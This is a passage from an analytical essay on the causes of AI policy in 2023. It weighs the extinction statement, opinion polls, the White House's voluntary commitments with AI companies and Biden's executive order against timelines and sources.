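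He had also changed his mind. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* quotes him as saying that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer did. A warning from somebody who recently held the opposite view is more surprising, and therefore more informative, than the same warning from a lifelong critic.

Hinton hadn't signed the pause letter while he worked for Google. His resignation freed him to sign the extinction statement, and the center approached him early. The resignation also gave newspapers a story about a person, four weeks before the statement came out. It is less clear whether it influenced any official. Vice President Harris met the company heads three days after the news broke, but the White House had almost certainly begun to arrange that meeting before then.

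### Questions at the White House

On the afternoon of 30 May, a reporter asked press secretary Jean-Pierre whether President Biden agreed that AI posed an extinction risk "right up there with nuclear war and a pandemic". According to the transcript by Rev (2023), she did not say whether he agreed. She called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said that the country had to mitigate its risks before it could seize the opportunities. She also mentioned the recent meeting where the administration had told chief executives to make sure products were safe before release.

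She also called the text a letter "from Elon Musk and CEOs". Musk had signed the pause letter, but the center did not name him among the notable signatories of this statement, so she probably confused the two.

The next day another reporter asked John Kirby, the spokesman for the National Security Council, whether the council took the warning seriously. According to the White House transcript, Kirby replied that the administration had taken both the promise and the challenges of AI seriously "since coming into office". He pointed to the same meeting and concluded, "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously."

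In its newsletter the following week, the Center for AI Safety contrasted this with the laughter at the March briefing and wrote that the administration was now "striking a different tune". It cited a new federal plan for AI research that called for work on the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. But the White House had released the plan on 23 May, a week before the statement, so the mention of existential risk looks more like the work of specialists than a response to headlines.

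Both the tone at the podium and the question changed between March and May. The prediction that drew laughter in March came from a researcher whom probably few people in the room had heard of, while the May warning came from company heads whom the vice president had just met, and a press secretary could hardly laugh at them. The substance of the replies changed less. Both times Jean-Pierre answered that the administration was already dealing with the problem, and even in March she had said that the White House understood the signatories' concern, as The Independent reported.

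The meeting took place on 4 May, so the statement can't have caused it. In the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), a senior official introduced that day's measures by telling reporters that innovation was accelerating, that AI's applications were getting broader, and that new tools were reaching the market. This is close to the explanation that ChatGPT alone caused the policy surge, but the official might have opened the same way even if everyone involved had the pause letter in mind.

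### Von der Leyen's speech

The statement was quoted more prominently in Europe. On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in full in her annual speech to the European Parliament (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, 2023). She attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" and said there was "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide the technology responsibly.

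She then called on the Parliament and the member states to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. She said the world needed a scientific panel on AI's risks and benefits, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, with technology companies among its members. She also said that Europe would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups and that countries should work towards minimum global standards.

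The AI Act was much older than the statement, which can at most have added some urgency. The statement more plausibly influenced the proposal for a panel, because a body that tells governments what scientists think about a global danger is a natural response to a warning from scientists. The offer to start-ups is evidence against such influence, since it would help more companies to build AI. Because the statement made no demands, a speaker could use it to introduce all of these proposals, whereas a speaker who quoted the pause letter would have had to explain why Europe wasn't pausing.

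The speech at least shows that the leader of a major institution knew of the warning and thought it worth repeating to legislators more than three months later. Rishi Sunak had responded within days, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #11* quotes the UN secretary-general as saying that the world "must take these warnings seriously". None of the twelve European legislators, British ministers or White House officials who discussed the pause letter had gone that far.

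### What the polls measured

Several organisations surveyed Americans that summer. Two of them, Reuters and the Pew Research Center, are neutral on AI policy, while a third, the AI Policy Institute, campaigns for stricter rules. Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, asked about the statement itself within days of its publication.

| Poll | Dates in 2023 | Sample | Question | Result |
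| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 9–15 May | 4,415 adults | Does AI threaten humanity's future? | 61% yes, 22% no |
| Rethink Priorities | Early June | About 2,400 adults | Do you support the extinction statement? | 59% support, 26% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, with YouGov | 18–21 July | 1,001 voters | Should AI development slow down or speed up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Pew | 31 July–6 August | 11,201 adults | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned, 10% more excited |

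The Center for AI Safety cited the 61 per cent figure in its press release and wrote that the statement "affirms growing public sentiment". One poll can't show that sentiment was growing, but this one does show that most Americans were already uneasy two weeks before the statement, so the statement can't have created that majority.

In December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Pew found that 38 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. The rise to 52 per cent in eight months is large, but the effect of the warnings is hard to isolate because the same period included the spread of ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4, Hinton's resignation and both open letters. Pew's question was also about AI in daily life, so respondents may have been concerned about job losses or spam rather than extinction.

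Fewer people worried specifically about extinction. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause it, and they put support for the six-month pause at about 60 per cent. If the two figures are comparable, a fair number of people wanted a pause without fearing extinction, and campaigners who took support for a slowdown as agreement with their own reasons were mistaken.

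The Rethink Priorities survey supports the same conclusion. Most respondents supported the statement, but when the researchers asked which of several dangers was most likely to wipe out humanity, few chose AI and far more chose nuclear war. The answers are consistent if respondents thought a smaller risk deserved equal attention, but it is more likely that many supported the statement because it sounded sensible and they saw no harm in it.

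### High agreement, low priority

None of the questions in the table asked people to weigh AI against other issues. Gallup comes closer by regularly asking Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. In 2023 they mostly named the government, inflation, the economy and immigration. No more than about 1 per cent named technology of any kind.

Political scientists call the weight that voters give to an issue its salience. A voter who wants AI to slow down but chooses a candidate on inflation gives politicians no electoral reason to act on AI. Public opinion could have produced the measures of 2023 only if the public was concerned before the decisions were made, and officials knew about that concern and treated it as a reason to act. The Reuters poll found concern before the July commitments and everything after them, and officials could easily have seen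 the results because the poll was in the news. But the low salience of AI makes it doubtful that they treated this concern as a reason to act.

Opinion could still have mattered in a weaker way. Only 8 per cent of voters wanted AI to move faster, so a government that acted on its risks would offend hardly anybody outside the industry. Officials may also have worried about future blame. A minister who believes a disaster is possible can expect voters to ask afterwards why nobody prevented it, even if they care little about the issue today. That would give the minister a reason to act, but somebody must first convince the minister that the disaster is possible, and a poll of the general public can't do that.

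A better argument for the view that alarm drove policy is that leaders respond less to polls than to what serious newspapers print and eminent people say. The events of May and September fit this reasonably well. Reporters put the statement to the White House on two successive days. Jean-Pierre, Kirby and von der Leyen all discussed it without mentioning a poll, although a spokesperson could conveniently have added that most Americans agreed. Von der Leyen cited the experts as her authority. Some of the elite were alarmed themselves. In a poll at a Yale meeting of chief executives, cited in the center's June newsletter, 42 per cent thought that AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years.

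This version of the argument needs evidence about coverage. The Center for AI Safety lists the New York Times, CNN, Fox News, Bloomberg and the BBC among the outlets that reported the statement. The list shows that the statement was widely reported, including by American television networks on both sides of the political divide, but not how much coverage of extreme risks increased. To measure the increase, a researcher would have to count articles about extreme risks in the same outlets for some weeks before and after 29 March, when the pause letter became public, and again around 30 May.

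Even a careful count of articles would be hard to interpret for May, because Hinton's resignation, the White House meeting, Altman's testimony and OpenAI's proposal for an international agency all made news in the four weeks before the statement. Governments also generate coverage when they act, so if articles about extinction multiplied after a president or prime minister had mentioned it, the newspapers would be following the politicians.

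The reply about elites also makes public alarm harder to distinguish from private advice, because Altman and Amodei had contributed to both. An official who began to take extinction seriously in June might have got the idea from the front page or from a meeting. The front page might also have convinced an official that an earlier private warning wasn't just one executive's odd opinion. To separate the two influences, a researcher would need to find an official who had no contact with the companies or their advisers and who changed course after reading the statement. Jean-Pierre's remark about Musk suggests that she hadn't read it closely.

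## The companies' voluntary commitments of July 2023

The voluntary commitments took 78 days to produce, from the White House meeting with four chief executives on 4 May 2023 to the announcement on 21 July. The extinction statement came out a third of the way through and may have made some companies more willing to sign.

The companies also helped write their own commitments, so if self-interest explains any of the 2023 measures, it should explain these.

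### From the meeting to the announcement

On 4 May, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google met for two hours with Vice President Harris and nine senior officials, including the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, and one of his deputies, Bruce Reed. President Biden came in briefly and told the executives he hoped they could "educate us as to what you think is most needed to protect society", according to The Ghana Report's *White House tells tech CEOs they have ‘moral duty’ on AI*.

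In its readout of the meeting, the White House (2023) listed three subjects: how open companies should be about their systems, how to evaluate the systems' safety, and how to protect them from attack. All three reappear in the July commitments. Officials therefore seem to have had a rough outline before the companies proposed anything, unless the companies had suggested the subjects beforehand.

According to Politico Magazine's profile of Reed, published that autumn, officials asked the executives to come back within about a month with proposed rules, and Reed's office then worked out the text with the companies. The official readout contains no such request, only a promise by the executives to "continue engaging". But the profile's account fits an interview Zients gave on 9 June, 36 days after the meeting. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023)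 quotes him telling the podcast Pod Save America that companies were "stepping forward with commitments that we're working on right now".

In these weeks the White House also held a second meeting with the companies at their request, this time on cybersecurity, according to the official fact sheet reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The Daily Caller News Foundation noted that on 19 June Biden attended a fundraiser hosted by Microsoft's chief technology officer. By the time Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders to discuss AI in July, officials had been working on the text with the companies for at least a month. The White House also consulted 20 foreign governments about the commitments, so much of the text must have existed some time before the announcement.

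Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) described the commitments as the product of "months of behind-the-scenes lobbying". This could mean either that the companies lobbied the government or that the White House lobbied the companies. It sounds like the first, but the article's next sentence is about Biden and Harris warning the executives in May, which makes the second equally plausible.

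### Eight promises, few of them new

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text. Most of its eight promises described something that at least some of the seven companies already did or had said they would do:

| Promise | New in July 2023? |
| --- | --- |
| Test models internally and with outside experts, including for help with weapons, hacking and the ability to copy themselves | Mostly not. OpenAI had described such tests when it released GPT-4 in March |
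| Share safety information with other companies and governments through a forum | Largely new, though four of the companies launched a forum five days later |
| Protect the weights of unreleased models from theft | Not in aim, since the weights were valuable trade secrets |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Partly. OpenAI had started a reward programme for security flaws in April |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | Partly. Google and Microsoft had announced plans in May |
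| Publish reports on models' abilities, limits and risks | Partly. OpenAI had published one on GPT-4 |
| Research bias, privacy and other risks to society | No. Large companies already had teams working on this |
| Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | No. Companies were already doing this and advertising it |

Contemporary observers mostly thought the companies were already doing much of what they promised. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), called red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) a practice in which many AI companies already engaged. On the day of the May meeting, all four companies attending had agreed to a public evaluation of their systems, according to Akin's *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs*. The New York Times, in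 a report reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, cited experts who thought the companies' practices already reflected the promises. Bloomberg Government gave the package slightly more credit, writing that it "formalizes and expands" existing measures.

The scope was also narrow. Where a promise mentioned particular models, it applied only to models more powerful than any then released, so no company had to change a product it already sold. Under a literal reading, a company that stayed slightly behind its rivals would never have had to test anything. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that when eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

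The watermarking promise was also narrower than it looked. The full text covers only audio and visual material, although Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) reported that the promise covered text, and the fact sheet referred broadly to "content". Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien noticed this gap in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

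### What the companies gained and what they gave up

The New York Times reporters thought the companies wanted to "forestall, or shape" legislation by policing themselves, and to look thoughtful about a new technology. Members of Congress had introduced several bills in the preceding weeks, and Axios warned that the commitments could become a reason to delay the tougher bills.

The companies also got practical help. The government briefed leading laboratories on cybersecurity, which protected their most valuable property. Ee and O'Brien add that the White House's endorsement of information sharing might calm fears that cooperating with rivals on safety would break antitrust law.

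The omissions are better evidence of the companies' influence than the promises are. The commitments don't require a company to disclose its training data, pay the writers and artists whose work it used, do anything about lost jobs, or hold back a model that fails its tests. They also don't settle when a company may let anyone download its model. The seven companies disagreed about that, and Meta had released a powerful model for download three days before the announcement. The New York Times reporters called the result "largely the lowest common denominator", as one would expect of a text that seven competitors had to accept. But a White House that wanted seven signatures quickly would have dropped the same subjects without any company asking, so the omissions don't show who removed those subjects.

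In return, the companies accepted outside testers and agreed to publish at least some results on dangerous capabilities. Their promises also gave critics a list to check them against, as Wang and colleagues later did for the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

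The scores are lower than one would expect if the companies had only promised what they already did. But a zero means that the researchers found no public proof, and a company may do something without publishing it. This matters most for the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored nothing. Companies have good reasons to guard their weights and to keep their methods secret. The six highest scorers all came from the original seven, which could mean that those who helped to write the terms found them easier to keep, or simply that very large companies publish more. The study can't show whether any company behaved differently because it had signed, and Wang and colleagues want future commitments to include disclosures that would show this.

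Self-interest could have led the companies to make the commitments in two ways. Companies that wanted to avoid binding rules would probably have offered mild promises and presented them as sufficient, while companies that wanted rules to burden smaller rivals would probably have pushed for something like licences. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, suspected the second motive. He told NPR that established firms like such arrangements because they expect "the rules of the road are going to benefit us" (Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023)). Microsoft did say in July that it supported licensing, along with a national registry of high-risk systems.

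But the commitments contain no licence, and they were open to newcomers. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) includes the smaller developers Cohere and Stability AI among the eight. The commitments fit better with a wish to avoid binding rules, except that their text describes them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations and says they will last only until regulation replaces them. A company hoping to head off regulation is unlikely to have chosen that language, so the government probably insisted on it. On the day of the announcement, the White House also said it was preparing an executive order.

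The company explanation also passes its hoop test, since there is no sign that the companies fought the commitments in private and lost. This is weak evidence, because the commitments required so little of them. Company interest explains well why seven companies signed and why the text was mild, but not why the White House called the meeting.

### Obama's part

In November 2023, aides to Barack Obama and President Biden said that Obama had helped. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) quotes an Obama aide as saying that Obama met AI industry leaders and pressed them on national security, bias and discrimination. The Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months* (2023), which had confirmation from both offices, credits him with "a key role in implementing the agreement" on testing models before release.

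The dates limit what he can have caused. According to the Examiner, Biden first asked for his help by phone in June, and they met for lunch later that month. The forum Campfyre, in a summary of a press report, dates the lunch to 27 June. Zients had said 18 days earlier that commitments were in preparation and would be announced "relatively shortly". The lunch was too late to explain the meeting in May, the decision to seek voluntary promises or the first work on the text. Nobody has published the date of the phone call, but even 1 June, the earliest possible date, was four weeks after the meeting.

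Obama could still have helped to get the signatures, because the announcement came six weeks after Zients' interview. The aides' claims are mostly about this kind of help, in pressing executives and putting an agreement into effect. The Examiner also reports that Obama discussed AI with Biden in 2022, after noticing that the tools had improved. If so, he might have influenced Biden's thinking well before May through their existing relationship, but the only evidence for the conversation is a recollection a year later, and no known decision followed from it.

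Zients told ABC that Obama's advice had been "critical". Officials don't often credit an outsider by name, so the statement has some weight, but less than it normally would, because Obama was the most popular figure in Biden's party and an election was a year away. Testing the claim properly would require asking the executives whether they had hesitated to sign before Obama spoke to them.

### Speed, form and content

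Eleven weeks is quick for a government, largely because a voluntary promise needs no vote in Congress and no formal rule-making. Bloomberg Law reported in June that the voluntary effort arose partly from concern that the regulatory process might work too slowly, and in July Zients said that the government needed legislation to get "the regulatory authority to hold the private sector accountable" (Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023)). An administration that wanted results by the summer had few other options, whether it was reacting to frightened scientists, private advisers or ChatGPT. The companies would also have preferred a voluntary promise. All four explanations therefore predict the voluntary form about equally, so it does little to show which is right. It would be more telling if officials had prepared a binding measure and then dropped it for a promise,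 but nothing in the public record suggests that they did.

Public alarm explains the companies' actions slightly better. After signing the extinction statement in May, Altman and Amodei could hardly have refused in July to promise safety tests. But Meta, whose leaders hadn't signed the statement, made the same commitments. Landers and Barr report that Biden had seen a demonstration of ChatGPT and some fake videos of himself in April. That supports ChatGPT as the explanation for the White House's actions, although somebody had to arrange the demonstration and choose what to show him.

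The content of the commitments is better evidence of who advised the White House than of what frightened it. ChatGPT's popularity could have led officials to ask for watermarks and research on bias without specialist advice. It is less likely to have led them to ask for "insider threat" programmes to protect model weights, or for tests of whether a model could "self-replicate". Those ideas hadn't appeared in the pause letter or the extinction statement.

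They point to specialists, but not necessarily to outside advisers. OpenAI and Anthropic employed people who had worked on such risks for years, and OpenAI had already published the results of a test for self-replication. Because the companies helped draft the text, they are the most obvious source of its references to these risks. An earlier draft from a think tank or a foundation's adviser would change that judgement.

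### The charge that the text was toothless

Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the commitment was "toothless" and that everything would "continue on essentially as normal". Critics on the left said much the same. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that later hired Reed, recalled that social media companies had offered "a lot of lip service". O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* that the companies had promised outside oversight without saying who would carry it out.

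Officials conceded much of this. Zients called the commitments "a good start, but it's just a start", and Biden said there was "a lot more work to do together" (White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023)). They argued that the technology was moving too fast to wait for Congress and that the commitments were what they could get in the time. They had social media in mind, where they thought the government had waited too long. Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, admitted to Axios that the government couldn't tell whether a given AI product was safe, which she called "a bad place to be in".

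Some outside experts partly agreed with them. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wrote that the seven included most of the companies able to build the most advanced systems, and that this made even voluntary promises "a meaningful development" (CNAS, 2023).

The officials' reply convincingly explains why the commitments were voluntary, since they couldn't have passed a law in eleven weeks, but it explains the vague wording less well. Without a new law, the companies could still have promised to publish a progress report after six months, as Wang and colleagues now recommend. When Axios asked about checks on progress, the White House couldn't give a timeline. The need to get seven competitors to sign explains that gap much better than lack of time does.

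## The White House decision to issue an executive order

The White House announced the companies' commitments on 21 July 2023 and said the same day that it was preparing an executive order, which is a president's written instruction to the federal government. Such an order can tell agencies how to use the powers that existing laws give them, but it can't create new powers, and a later president can cancel it.

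The decision to write this executive order is hard to date. On 20 June, an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023) described Jeff Zients' office as developing a set of federal actions on AI, with top officials meeting two or three times a week. It is unclear whether those plans included an order yet. The decision had been made by 21 July, so anything that reached the White House after that date could not have caused it, though it could still have affected the text.

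### American AI policy before ChatGPT

The federal government had worked on AI under three presidents by the time ChatGPT appeared. Obama's White House published a report on it in 2016. Pirate Wires, a publication critical of Biden's approach, credits the first Trump administration with getting "the ball rolling" on national policy.

In October 2022, Biden's Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It said that automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate and should protect people's data. It also said that people should know when they are dealing with such a system and be able to choose a human instead. Fortune's *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products that they must address* (2023) noted that the Blueprint set out no specific enforcement actions.

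Congress had meanwhile told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a voluntary framework for managing AI's risks. NIST issued two drafts in 2022 and the final version in January 2023, so ChatGPT can't have affected it much.

The toughest measure was aimed at China. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Ben Buchanan, who advised the White House on AI, said in an interview with ChinaTalk (*Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025) that a small group of officials had arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power was central to AI. They had seen research from 2020 showing that models improved predictably with more of it, and they spent 2021 and 2022 getting the controls into place.

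Buchanan had come from a Georgetown research centre. Open Philanthropy provided almost all of the centre's funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. He argues that the controls made sense even for people who didn't expect very powerful AI, because the same chips help with nuclear weapons and codebreaking.

The chip controls show that the administration could take a binding and expensive step on AI before ChatGPT and the open letter appeared. But it took nearly two years to do so, and neither the controls nor the Blueprint required American developers to test their models or report on them.

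A law could have done more than an executive order. In July 2022 a House committee approved a bipartisan privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have made large companies assess their algorithms for harm, but the full House never voted on it. Biden was still asking Congress for privacy legislation when he announced the executive order, as Williams (2023) noted in *Summary*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The bill's failure helps explain why the initiative moved to the White House, but it explains the timing less well because Congress had been failing to pass such a law for years.

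### The president sees ChatGPT

In March 2023, Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, demonstrated ChatGPT to Biden on a laptop in the Oval Office. She described the meeting a year later in a WIRED interview with Steven Levy that Ben's Bites reproduces. Biden had just given Bruce Springsteen a medal and joked about a lawsuit between New Jersey and Delaware. Prabhakar and her colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain the case to a first grader and to write a Supreme Court brief, then produced a song about it in Springsteen's style. They also generated a picture of Biden's dog behind the president's desk. She recalled Biden saying, "Wow, I can't believe it could do that."

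The medal ceremony was on 21 March. If the demonstration followed within a few days, it came before the pause letter was public. But Landers and Barr, citing a White House official, dated a demonstration with a picture of the same dog to April. Prabhakar spoke of "demonstrations", so there may have been two, or one of the witnesses may be slightly wrong about the date. If it was in April, Biden's staff could have arranged it because the letter was in the news. Even so, a demonstration that included a rock song and a picture of a dog was probably not meant to brief the president on human extinction.

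On 4 April Biden discussed AI with his council of science advisers, which Prabhakar co-chaired. When asked that day whether AI was dangerous, he said, "It remains to be seen. Could be." If he had read about the pause letter, which newspapers had covered six days earlier, it hadn't convinced him that AI was dangerous. A month later his press secretary said he "has been extensively briefed on ChatGPT and knows how it works", according to the Press Herald.

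*Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that the science council and the cabinet each devoted two meetings to AI before the signing. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Reed mentioned fake images of the president, bad machine-written poetry and software that could clone a voice from a three-second recording.

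Boak and O'Brien add that these false images and sounds led Biden to prioritise labelling AI-generated material. He also worried about scammers phoning older people and imitating their relatives' voices. The order directed the Commerce Department to write guidance on labelling and watermarks. Few other accounts of the order's origins connect a specific provision to something Biden had seen. The pause letter had also asked for watermarks, but seeing a fake of himself was enough to make Biden want them.

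### Tristan Harris and Bruce Reed

Tristan Harris, a former Google employee known for criticising social media, briefed Reed privately on AI. Reed had helped to set up Harris's organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, in 2018.

Harris was also one of the year's busiest public campaigners, so the briefing is not a clear success for private advice. In a March talk he said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of humans going extinct through failure to control AI. He signed the pause letter, as Fox News Radio's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) reported, though a profile in Time wrongly says that he released it. On 20 June he was among the critics and experts who met Biden at a San Francisco hotel. Within about a week he had described the meeting on national radio and spoken at the Aspen Ideas festival, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *In the Press*.

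Harris's radio interview, WUNC's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023), is a rare account by an outsider of what he said in private while the White House was still working on its plans. Harris concentrated on "truth, trust and democracy" with Biden, and gave the examples of a fake video of the president announcing a military draft and a fake photograph of the Pentagon after a bombing. He didn't mention raising extinction. When the interviewer quoted his March talk and asked whether he was among the worried half of researchers, he avoided a direct answer. Harris had warned large audiences about extinction, but his message to Biden was apparently much closer to what the president already feared.

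Harris also said he was discussing specific proposals with people in the administration, including Prabhakar's office. The only one he named was liability, which would make companies pay for harm their models caused. The order doesn't impose this, and a president couldn't have imposed it without Congress, so the proposal isn't evidence that he influenced the text.

The case that Harris influenced how officials thought about the problem is stronger. He told Time that social media had been society's first contact with AI and that generative AI was the second, more dangerous one. Boak and O'Brien report that Biden also had social media in mind. Reed could have passed the idea from Harris to Biden, but Reed had criticized the social media companies for years, as had Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who was also at the San Francisco meeting. In Britain, Damian Collins had made much the same comparison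 in April. With so many people making similar arguments, we can't tell whether Biden's view came from Harris.

The date of the briefing also matters. If it took place before late March, it could have helped put AI on Reed's agenda. By May, he was meeting with the heads of four AI companies and already knew the subject was important. In his interview with Boak and O'Brien, Reed described what Biden had seen and didn't mention Harris.

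The relationship gave Harris access. More than 27,000 people had signed the pause letter by early May, but very few of them could brief the deputy chief of staff. Harris's fame as a campaigner presumably helped him get a meeting with Biden, and knowing Reed probably did too. He seems to have used both private advice and public pressure. Two days after meeting the president, he was urging radio listeners to call their members of Congress.

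### Obama and *Mission: Impossible*

Barack Obama gave his advice after ChatGPT had reached the Oval Office. The Washington Examiner reports that Biden asked for Obama's help with "a key order" in June, and that Obama then joined several conversations about regulation with Zients, Reed and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. If the newspaper's wording is exact, Biden already had an order in mind when he asked for help.

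An Obama aide told Landers and Barr that the former president had built on work the administration "had already begun". The aide had reason to exaggerate Obama's role, so this more modest account is believable. The subjects the aides say he raised are all in the order, but discrimination was also in the Blueprint, and Biden had been thinking about fake images since the spring. Obama may have strengthened the position of officials who wanted a broad order without having given them the idea.

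The evidence that *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* influenced the order is weaker. Biden watched the film, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, one weekend at Camp David. Hagy and Jones (2023) wrote in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order* that it had helped inspire him to sign. They based this on Reed's remark to the Associated Press that, even if Biden had somehow not been worried about AI beforehand, the film gave him "plenty more to worry about". Reed was joking, and meant that Biden was already concerned.

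The release date given by Hagy and Jones rules the film out as the origin of the order. It came out on 12 July, nine days before the White House said an order was on the way, and officials had been meeting several times a week since at least June. The film could still have added to Biden's interest in the final text. On 26 October, at the end of a week with a mass shooting in Maine and a war in the Middle East, he spent 70 minutes going through the order with his aides in the Oval Office, instead of the planned 30.

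### Why the order was so large

The order ran to about 20,000 words, which Prabhakar told Levy was deliberate. Fraud, security risks, discrimination, loss of privacy and threats to workers would "manifest in different ways for different people over different timelines", so the White House tried to deal with all of them.

The lack of a new law also made the executive order longer. Existing law already bans discrimination by lenders and employers, but different agencies enforce it in different industries. Zients quoted Biden as saying that "we need to pull every lever we can". To cover every industry without Congress, the White House had to write instructions to each agency.

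Biden's allies wanted a broad order too. Boak and O'Brien describe "significant pressure" from labour and civil rights groups, which wanted the White House to deal with harm AI was already causing. In July, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of several such groups, including the country's largest union federation. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting with Consumer Protection, Labor, and Civil* links their discussion to the Blueprint. In August, campaigners used two hacking conferences in Las Vegas to press the administration further, as Miller (2023) reported in *Advocates Call for White House Action on AI Harms*.

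One of the closest public models for the order came from a think tank with ties to the Democratic Party. In early May, Center for American Progress' *White House Must Take More Action To Address AI Concerns* (2023) called for an executive order that would make agencies follow the Blueprint, use NIST's framework and plan for job losses, and would create a White House council on AI. Biden's order did create such a council. The think tank also wanted the security agencies to work out how to "shut down runaway AI systems", which the order left out. It argued that new chatbots had shown everyone why the Blueprint was needed, and it didn't mention the pause letter. The proposal and the order may be similar partly because they drew on the same sources, since the White House was already planning new guidance on how agencies used AI, which it announced the same week.

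Much of the rest also came from plans that people inside or close to the government already had. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, asked Biden for large public investments in AI research. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review suggests that she got what she wanted, since the order has a section on public investment. One result was a pilot scheme to give academics computing power and data. But well before ChatGPT was released, Congress had ordered a task force to plan that scheme, and Li had been a member.

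The order's breadth suggests that many officials and groups with older plans saw that the president was about to sign an order and got their own subjects into it. If fear of extinction had been the main motive, a short order about the most powerful models would have been enough.

### How the officials' accounts changed

The administration's account begins with the Blueprint. At the signing, the vice president said that after the Blueprint, she and Biden had gone to the AI companies to make sure that the private sector committed to the Blueprint's principles (White House, *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris*, 2023). Two weeks later, Prabhakar said that the administration had set out its values "even before AI chatbots came into our lives" (in Cuéllar and Prabhakar, *The Future of AI Governance*, 2023). Brookings' *One year later, how has the White House AI executive order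 delivered* also begins with the Blueprint.

The dates in this account are accurate, but it makes the process look more direct than it was. The July commitments included protecting model weights and testing whether a model could copy itself, neither of which comes from the Blueprint's five principles. Both commitments fit better with the interests of the security officials around Buchanan.

Buchanan's account changed after he left government. In June 2024, as Biden's special adviser on AI, he told the Washington AI Network (2024) that AI had "been a priority of ours since 2021" and cited the Blueprint as an example. In late 2025, he talked to ChinaTalk mostly about chips and recalled that Sullivan had listened to his group "at a time when not many people cared about AI". Both accounts can be true if AI was a priority for a few people on the security staff and a minor subject for everyone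 else. The later account is more convincing because a serving official has to present the president as having been in charge all along.

Buchanan also told Ezra Klein, in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (2025), that the administration had been "building a foundation" for AI that would arrive after it left office. Prabhakar described the order mainly as a response to many kinds of harm, some already happening. Both were probably describing the order correctly, from different parts of the White House.

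Prabhakar and Buchanan agree that something changed in 2023. When asked which issues engaged Biden most after the demonstration, Prabhakar said the main change was "his sense of urgency". Buchanan remembered Biden saying at the signing that he had seen a fake video of himself and couldn't tell it from a real one. He called this "a catalyzing thing".

### Could ChatGPT alone have produced the order?

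Levy credited ChatGPT, writing that the order "all happened because ChatGPT had stunned the world". The timing mostly supports this. The Blueprint had been out for months without any sign of a large order to enforce it. Then Biden saw the chatbot, and by the summer his staff were meeting several times a week. Nearly every step in the officials' accounts could have happened without either open letter, including the demonstration, the science council and the meeting with the companies.

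But it is much less plausible that ChatGPT would have led to this order whoever was in office. Britain's ministers had access to the same chatbot in April 2023 and first announced a programme that was mostly about growth. In Washington, the person who introduced Biden to ChatGPT ran the office that had written the Blueprint, Biden's deputy chief of staff had a long record of criticising technology companies, and his security staff had spent two years thinking about computing power. The president paid attention to these people because of ChatGPT. With a different staff, he might have signed an order about investment and competition with China.

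Without ChatGPT, the same officials would probably have kept producing chip controls and guidance for agencies, but they seem unlikely to have gotten a president to spend 70 minutes on the text of an AI order in a week like that one.

### The missing letters

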